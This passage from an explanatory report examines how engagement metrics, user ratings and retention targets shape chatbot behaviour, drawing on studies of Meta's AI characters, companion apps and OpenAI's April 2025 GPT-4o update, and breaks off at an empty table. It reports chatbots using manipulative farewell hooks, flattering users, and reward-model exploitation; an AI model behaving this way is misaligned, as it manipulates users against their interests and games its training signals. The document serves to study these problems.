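The table shows the eight versions tested after the launch, each against the production model of the time. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the production model's on the same prompt. Meta calculated it both for prompts from the public and for those from its internal testers.

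| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

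The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, from V14, and 19.4% in depth, from V13. Each metric rose in seven of the eight tests, though not in the same seven, and several of the small changes could be noise. Some of the gains came from images rather than better conversation. Adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7% in V9, and V10 began to send pictures without being asked.

Most users would welcome some of the changes. Between V2 and V8, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and the model later refused fewer harmless requests. But the tuning also weakened other abilities, at least at first. V7 scored 50.5% on a standard mathematics test, against 68% for the general-purpose Llama model from the same family.

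### The version that scored too well

V12 had the highest win rate of any version on public prompts, at 70.7%, but breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably, which is the extremal kind of Goodhart's law.

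The team then set a ceiling of 65% on win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and says that V13 to V15 kept to it. The paper's own results don't quite support that. By the measure that gave V12 its 70.7%, V14 scored 68.1%, and V14 had the best breadth of all. V11 had also exceeded the ceiling, and its depth rose by 18.2%. (A second reward model, which compares two replies directly, put V12 at 66.8% and V14 at 64%, which does fit the rule.)

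The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning. It was 27 points for V12 and never more than 11 for any other version. The team also treats a large gap as a warning sign, but one clear failure isn't enough to show which rule would catch the next one.

Meta counted V12 as a failure because people used it less, and by that standard a version that raised depth because people found it hard to stop would have been a success. Nie and colleagues say the product is for entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but they report no measure of users' wellbeing, such as a survey about loneliness, sleep or whether people were glad of the time they spent, even though trials elsewhere have linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness. Meta checked replies for safety, needless refusals and a preachy tone, but those checks don't measure how the chatbot affects users. The seven-day tests were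 also too short to reveal the kind of reversal Facebook saw over two years.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Logs rarely show whether someone wants a conversation to continue, but a goodbye is a fairly clear sign that they want to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot logs, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

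The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and coded them for manipulation. In some replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it suggested that it would suffer or hinted at something worth staying for.

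Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one such tactic. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, used none. Chai had openly trained for longer conversations, yet its rate was the lowest of the five. The audit can't show where the tactics came from. A reward for longer chats could produce them, but so could a clingy character written by a user, or the fiction in a model's training data.

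De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion responded with one of six randomly chosen replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
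| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A demand for an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The curiosity hook was the strongest. It drew more than 15 times as many messages as the goodbye and raised the average by 1.3 standard deviations. It also kept people about 82 seconds longer, which is 9% of a 15-minute session. A product team that saw a gain of that size could easily conclude that the model had improved.

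Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the hook were more curious than those who got a plain goodbye (68 against 52 on a 100-point scale, after a 15-minute chat), but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more (57 against 58). The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long-standing bond. The more forceful replies worked partly by making some people angry enough to write back and complain. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations from the first experiment and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving, and many were simply being polite.

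In a final experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and each saw one of the replies. The pleading and arm-grabbing replies raised their stated intention to quit from 46 to at least 70 out of 100, while the curiosity hook left it about the same, at 43. So the tactic that held people longest was one they didn't resent, and a company that relied on complaints might never detect it.

Participants in these experiments were paid and said goodbye when the software told them to, so people who really need to leave may be less likely to keep talking. The last experiment measured reactions to a single exchange, and replies meant to prolong the conversation might become less effective if they came at the end of every chat for months. But the randomised design makes it fairly clear that the wording of one reply caused the extra messages.

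### Closing questions and long answers in general assistants

General assistants such as ChatGPT can use the same curiosity hook even when the user hasn't said goodbye. For example, an answer about removing a wine stain might end by offering to reveal the mistake most people make. MediaCat UK reports a wave of complaints about such endings, known as "chatbait", around the time of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 update. Some users said the promised information never came or didn't exist. Within two days of the first post, people were sharing instructions for turning the endings off. The outlet suggests that the update's focus on long conversations might be responsible, but says the habit may also have emerged without OpenAI adding it.

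Researchers who have closely read assistants' conversations describe a similar pattern. Grosser, in *New Paper on ChatGPT's "Praise/Prompt Envelope" and How It Keeps You Talking*, describes work with Søren Pold on replies that open with affirmation and then encourage the user to continue. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a set of case studies, compares chatbots with improvisers, who build on each other's ideas but also create tension, whereas the chatbots in the study just kept validating the user. Both papers interpret this as a way to prolong use. That explanation is plausible, but close reading can't confirm it, and training on users' ratings can also produce flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

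An assistant sometimes needs to end its reply with a question, such as which day someone wants to take a train to Leeds. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a fault when an assistant uses tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency "beyond what users actually asked for". This is one of nine faults that the paper checks for in 26 recent models, using 969 opening messages that are real user queries or rewritten versions of them. Grok-4.7 had the lowest overall fault rate, 13.8%, and its predecessor Grok-3, from 19 months earlier, had the highest, 67.3%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models fell only slightly between February and September 2026, from 30.8% to 28.6%, while DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at around 60%.

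These rates combine all nine faults. Engagement hooks weren't among the three most common, which were failing to disclose being an AI, standing in for human relationships, and flattery. The researchers chose messages that tend to provoke the faults, so the rates in everyday use should be lower. Still, Grok's improvement suggests that companies can reduce such behaviour quickly.

The longest conversations may be the most worrying. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the logs of people whose conversations had fed delusions, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Conversations also tended to run longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.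 These are correlations in an unusual group, and people who are already deeply involved may invite such messages. But a company that ranked its conversations by length would find conversations like these near the top, and might well train on them.

The evidence that engagement targets produce needlessly long answers is weaker. A company that counts minutes has a reason to favour answers that take longer to read, but one that counts messages may prefer a short answer that leaves something out. Meta's replies got slightly shorter as engagement rose, from an average of 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) in V1 to 45 in V15, though the team was also discouraging excessive length. When an assistant pads its answers, the cause may be a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher, as in Gao and colleagues' example, rather than a target for time spent.

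### When time is part of what the user wants

Irvine and colleagues argue that engagement is the right metric for a social chatbot because its purpose is to entertain. The argument has some merit. Taking ten hours to read doesn't make a novel a failure, and someone practising Spanish with a chatbot gets more practice in 40 minutes than in five. A lonely person may use a chatbot just for the conversation.

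People who use general assistants for emotional support do describe benefits. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 of them for six months through interviews and, in some cases, diaries. Participants valued an inexpensive listener that was always available and didn't judge them. One had given up therapy because of the cost and said talking to the chatbot made life feel much less lonely. Another was glad to have it but wished for a person to talk to instead. Participants also reported dependency and one-sided validation, and some kept using the chatbot despite worrying about it.

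The defence works best while the user wants to continue. It doesn't apply to the farewell hooks, because those users had said they were leaving and the hooks didn't make staying more enjoyable. Even in language practice, the minutes include time the learner spends stuck or repeating an exercise they have already mastered.

A general assistant also can't easily separate users who want company from those who want a quick answer. Most of Vecchione and colleagues' participants started with work, study or planning and drifted into personal conversation, often without noticing. The same person may want a two-line email at noon and an hour's conversation at midnight. A target that rewards more minutes or messages would push the assistant to prolong both exchanges.

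## Do users' ratings show that an answer helped them?

Companies can't tell from usage logs whether someone wanted a long conversation, but they can ask. Most assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers, and some companies use the clicks to choose between models or to train them. A click records what the user thought of the answer at that moment. Someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and reads "ten days" may click thumbs-up, even though eating rice that old could make them ill.

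### What each kind of rating records

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one answer or, in some companies' data, to the whole conversation. Emoji reactions are similar. In Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, a user can press and hold a reply and pick a heart. The heart has no negative counterpart, so a reply without one may have been poor or just ordinary.

In a side-by-side choice, the assistant shows two answers to the same request and the user picks one. Because the request is the same, the choice is evidence about the answers themselves, whereas a thumbs-up may partly reflect an easy question or a good reply earlier in the conversation. But the choice only shows which answer the user prefers, and both may be wrong.

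In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses without paired comparisons. They took a public dataset of paired answers, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on the remaining answers, each labelled good or bad. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a model trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This is encouraging for thumbs data, but someone had judged every pair in this dataset, whereas users of a real product choose whether to rate at all.

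A company can also infer satisfaction without asking for a rating, by having a second model read the user's next message and judge whether the previous answer worked. "Thanks, that fixed it" counts as a success, and "No, I asked for the 2024 figures" as a failure.

### Who leaves ratings, and how rarely

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation, because rating an answer interrupts the work it was for. Hearts are rarer, at about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of 16 people, found barriers that keep even experienced users from giving a chatbot useful feedback within a conversation.

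The few users who rate answers aren't a random sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. Anthropic says its own thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably overrepresents both notably helpful and notably bad conversations.

An approval rate can understate how often an assistant helps if users are more likely to rate unhelpful answers than helpful ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 90,000 help and 10,000 don't. Users rate 0.4% of the helpful answers and 2% of the unhelpful ones, always accurately. The company receives 360 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 64%, although 90% of the answers helped.

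Suppose a new version is warmer but no more helpful, and the warmth leads users to rate 0.6% of the helpful answers. Thumbs-up ratings rise to 540, and approval rises to 73%. Repeated A/B tests would show the same gain. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but satisfied users can still be more likely to rate one version than the other.

A company can correct part of the bias by weighting each topic by its share of conversations instead of its share of ratings:

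estimated approval = sum over topics of (topic's share of conversations × share of the topic's ratings that are positive)

If coding makes up 80% of conversations and gets 90% positive ratings, and relationship advice makes up 20% and gets 60%, the estimate is 84%. If each topic supplied half of the ratings, the raw average would be 75%. The method assumes that, within a topic, people are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. That assumption would fail for the warmer assistant above, and for any group of programmers who rate answers only when they are annoyed.

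### Inferring satisfaction from the next message

Nam and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to label developers' messages on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. They left out the first message of each conversation because the developer had no earlier answer to react to. The model at first wrongly labelled pasted error logs as negative, so they added a step to separate the logs from the developers' own words.

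The model labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, which gave the team about 13 times as many signals as the thumbs ratings. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the model's labels matched their final labels 75% of the time. The match was highest for negative messages, at 85%. Developers whose messages were more positive in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in use.

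Negative conversations averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. In this product, long conversations more often reflected problems than interest.

The imbalance between negative and positive messages could arise even if the assistant usually succeeded, because people have to tell it what to change if they want a better answer but can take a good one and leave without commenting. As Nam and colleagues point out, a developer may also be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with code that contains a subtle error.

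Human judges don't always agree on what counts as satisfaction either. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of a large study of ChatGPT use, reports that people labelling the quality of interactions reached a kappa of only 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier can't be shown to be accurate when the people who check it agree this little. Nam and colleagues' two raters reached 0.72, perhaps because judging the tone of a message is easier than judging whether an exchange went well.

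### How Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues wanted to train on real users' reactions because the paid annotators who normally compare answers follow the company's guidelines and may not share users' priorities. They chose heart reactions partly because these had the closest link with retention, defined as still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after the first visit. A ten-percentage-point rise in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

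Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. For a user with a 30% chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of 31.6%, and 7% lower odds means 28.5%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But someone who already likes Meta AI will probably both leave hearts and come back, so the analysis doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

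The team trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. It was much better at predicting averages. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts found in A/B tests.

The team then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weight on helpfulness was always 0.7 and the weight on safety 0.3. Each of these three goals had its own prompts and reward model. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and trained on the one that goal's reward model scored highest. Each chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from the public.

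| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" | Safety violations on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% | 11.4% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The smaller gain is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

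Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The formula Meta used for its AI characters gives a clearer measure, because it converts the gap between two scores into the chance that an annotator prefers one reply. By that formula, the moderate version's loss of 0.07 points means annotators would choose the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 points means they would choose it about 56% of the time. Helpfulness did fall, but most users wouldn't notice the difference in a single reply.

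Tone changed most visibly. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Both heart-trained versions also tended to close the conversation. They ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline and said goodbye far more often. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the aggressive version repeatedly says "bye" to a user typing gibberish.

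Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, so in the chatbot's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model therefore learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to write them. But saying goodbye early doesn't make users satisfied. Their satisfaction had led to both the farewell and the heart, which makes this an example of the causal kind of Goodhart's law.

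The extra goodbyes also explain little of the gain in hearts. At the rates in the table, a million replies from the aggressive version would contain about 21,000 more goodbyes than a million from the baseline and earn 280 more hearts, a 28% gain. Even if each extra goodbye had still doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the goodbyes would account for only about 2 percentage points of that gain. Most of the rest probably came from the cheerful tone.

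Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version and considered it a healthy balance. But its increase in goodbyes was about 60% of the aggressive version's, while its increase in hearts was about a third. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, so that the chatbot could say goodbye to someone who is leaving but not to someone who has just arrived.

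Chai's reward for continued conversation encouraged keeping people talking, while Meta's reward for hearts encouraged sending them away. The reward model for hearts also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since few people give a heart to a refusal, and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues would use its scores in launch decisions only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

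### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta changed only the weight on hearts, so its experiment shows fairly clearly what that weight did, but OpenAI changed several things at once when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The main accounts of what went wrong are OpenAI's own and a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

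OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions, with changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They narrowed these to a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those with some users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

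HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. A member of the team said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed this impression, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's other tests looked good, and it decided to launch HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

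The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the update was a mistake. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

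The two accounts differ on whether staff warned about sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag it, though some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be partly true if the team discussed the problem there but never formally objected.

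The two accounts also differ on the cause. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs signal, so an outsider can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

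The accounts also differ on how fully restoring an earlier version fixed the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as having more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that this version, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which supports their account.

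Two things could explain why users liked HH in a test but hated it in public. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and the average user may have continued to like it. Also, a compliment that is pleasant once soon looks false when it appears in every answer, so a rating of a single reply could miss what annoys people over a weekend.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users said it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. By October, OpenAI had a new target for daily users.

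### Do people approve of answers that harm them?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people who ask for advice about a conflict. They first measured how common flattery is by giving 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

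The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some used a chatbot that was about as sycophantic as commercial models, and the others used one that wasn't sycophantic.

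| Outcome, sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

People who got the sycophantic replies rated them 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the AI more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A company that trained on users' quality ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

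Participants' judgements depended on whether the reply took their side. A friendly, human-sounding style made no significant difference, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a person. Making an assistant sound more reserved would therefore probably not solve the problem. Participants often described the sycophantic replies as objective or fair, so they weren't knowingly choosing flattery over honest advice.

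The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval without including a neutral reply, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Participants' dislike of being told off may therefore explain some of the gap in ratings. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study also measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back or made peace.

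Evidence from a real product supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. For example, Claude might confirm that a partner is manipulative after hearing one side, or write a break-up message for the user to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations.

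A separate sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had followed. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements in ways they seemed to regret. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then complained that it didn't sound like them. But people who had come to believe something false, and in some cases had acted on it, still rated the conversation above average. Users can't report a harm in their ratings until they notice it, and someone who has come to believe that the neighbours are spying on them may be grateful to the assistant for agreeing.

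Ratings will often miss even the harms that users notice, because a person who regrets a message a week later has little reason to go back and change a thumbs-up. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and because the study is observational, there's no way to know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Selecting replies this way did not much change the share that were disempowering. So a company can build a reward model without the bias that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seem to have, but this one did little to discourage disempowering replies. The model that classified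 the replies was inconsistent, which may have made the result less reliable.

The same data shows why a company should be careful comparing ratings over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude's behaviour may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in it. Better models may also have given users fewer broken answers to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of what they rated.

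### The case for ratings

Ratings cost almost nothing to collect. If users rated answers as often as Google's developers did, an assistant that gives ten million answers a day would receive about 60,000 ratings, far more than a company could easily buy from annotators. Users' ratings also come from people who had the problem. A user who asked how to relight a boiler knows whether it lit, which an annotator can't learn by judging whether the instructions look clear.

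A thumbs-down is also easier to interpret than a thumbs-up, which may mean that the answer was right, kind or flattering. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, even as it explained how thumbs ratings had affected GPT-4o. Users may also reject a justified refusal or an honest answer they didn't want, such as being told that they can't claim a holiday as a business expense. But staff who read the conversation can often tell whether the answer was faulty or just unwelcome.

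Nam and colleagues propose using inferred satisfaction in a similar way, to find conversations worth reading rather than as a complete measure of how well the assistant is doing. Ratings used this way don't have to be representative. If 40 people click thumbs-down because the assistant keeps inventing train times, the company has found a fault it can fix, whatever the other 99% of users thought.

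## Does coming back show that people benefit?

Retention can be measured for every user, while few users rate answers. In August 2025 OpenAI said it wouldn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it would track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

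Coming back is some evidence that people benefit, because they drop tools that are no use to them. But they also keep returning to things they would rather use less, and sometimes to things they would be slightly happier without.

### From a signal to a target

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues couldn't see why that mattered, because they had always judged their work by how impressive the demonstrations were. By April 2025 the return rate was an important metric, and it counted in favour of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew.

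In October 2025, two months after OpenAI's statement, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

This goal is narrower than the August statement. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month to make sense of lab results counts as a success by the statement, but adds only a thirtieth of a user to the daily average. The daily count also combines two quantities:

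average daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users who open it on 3.5 days a week, which makes 500,000 daily users. The company can increase daily users by 5% by attracting 50,000 more weekly users with the same habits, or by getting the existing million to open the chatbot on 3.675 days a week, about one extra day every six weeks. Advertising or a lower price might attract the new users, but getting existing users to return more often takes an assistant that they find more useful or harder to leave alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report which approach the memo favoured.

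OpenAI had a target for weekly users too. It meant to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but was only about to do so in late July 2026, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since reached 1.2 billion active users. Breadth, one of the two metrics Meta set out to raise for its AI characters, is a similar target because it is average daily active users divided by the number of people in the test.

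### The case for counting returns

By the time people decide whether to come back to an assistant, they may know how its advice turned out. Someone might give a chatbot's bread recipe a thumbs-up before baking, then end up with a hard, dense loaf. After a few more bad loaves, they will probably look for recipes elsewhere, and the company can see that they left even though it can't see how the bread turned out.

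Retention is also harder than engagement to raise by wasting people's time. An assistant that needs ten messages for a two-message job gets more engagement that day but risks losing the user by the end of the month. Bing's engineers chose sessions per user as a metric partly for this reason. In Chai's 30-day test, the version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention.

Paying customers make the case stronger, because staying costs them money. OpenAI argued in August 2025 that its goals match its users' goals, since people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe for the long term. Receipts collected by the data firm YipitData suggest that subscribers do choose. The firm followed people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025:

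| Subscriptions in December 2025 | People | Still paying for ChatGPT six months later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 40,857 | 80.4% |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 2,439 | 72.5% |

Among people who had paid for both, 24.7% were paying only for Claude by the end of June, and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. So about 30% of the people who had two assistants to compare dropped one, usually ChatGPT.

The 80.4% is equivalent to losing about 3.6% of subscribers a month. The true loss may be higher, because YipitData may have missed some cancellations. Some of the people who stayed may just not have got round to cancelling. The figure also covers existing subscribers, many of whom had probably been paying for a while, so it is hard to compare with the 71% six-month retention in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services*, a January 2025 report that relies on another firm's data.

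### What the usage figures leave out

Retention is easier to assess for subscribers than for individual users as a whole. OpenAI publishes how much individuals use ChatGPT but not what share of them keep using it. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI sampled 0.1% of accounts created between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026 and followed them until the end of May. Only people who joined before December could have reached six months, so the six-month figures come from about six weeks of sign-ups. OpenAI left out anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days, and it doesn't say how many of the others later stopped. Its regularly updated data page, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers topics, regions and groups of users but doesn't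 give a retention rate either.

The large study that Thoughtful Technologist criticised, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), found that daily messages per weekly active user had grown in every sign-up cohort. That ratio can rise without anybody using ChatGPT more. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom send two messages a day and half six, for an average of four. If all the light users quit and the heavy users keep sending six, the average rises by 50%, to six.

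That can't be the whole explanation, because the study also shows total messages from the earliest users, who had signed up by the end of March 2023. That total dipped during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024, and by mid-2025 was higher than ever. People leaving can only reduce a total, so those who stayed must have been sending more. Chatterji and colleagues credit better models and users' gradual discovery of new uses for them. This explanation is reasonable and fits the view that people return because ChatGPT helps them, but message counts would also rise if people were using it more out of habit.

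### When the impulsive side decides

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Companies that infer what people want from their behaviour can make the same mistake, even if those companies care only about their users' happiness.

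In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay.

The reflective side gets an average value v from each item for as long as it is still interested, and after each item there is a probability q that its interest continues. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Once the reflective side has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and still cost W each, but the user can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". On average:

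items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the reflective side wanted, and the second covers the overrun. The reflective side also decides whether to visit. It knows about the overrun and stays away if the expected net value is negative.

The paper is about content platforms, but the items could be a chatbot's replies, and the moreishness could come from a teasing question at the end of each. If W = 1, v = 1.4 and q = 0.9, the user's reflective side wants ten replies on average and gains 0.4 from each.

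| Moreishness (p) | Replies per visit | Net value per visit | Does the user come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
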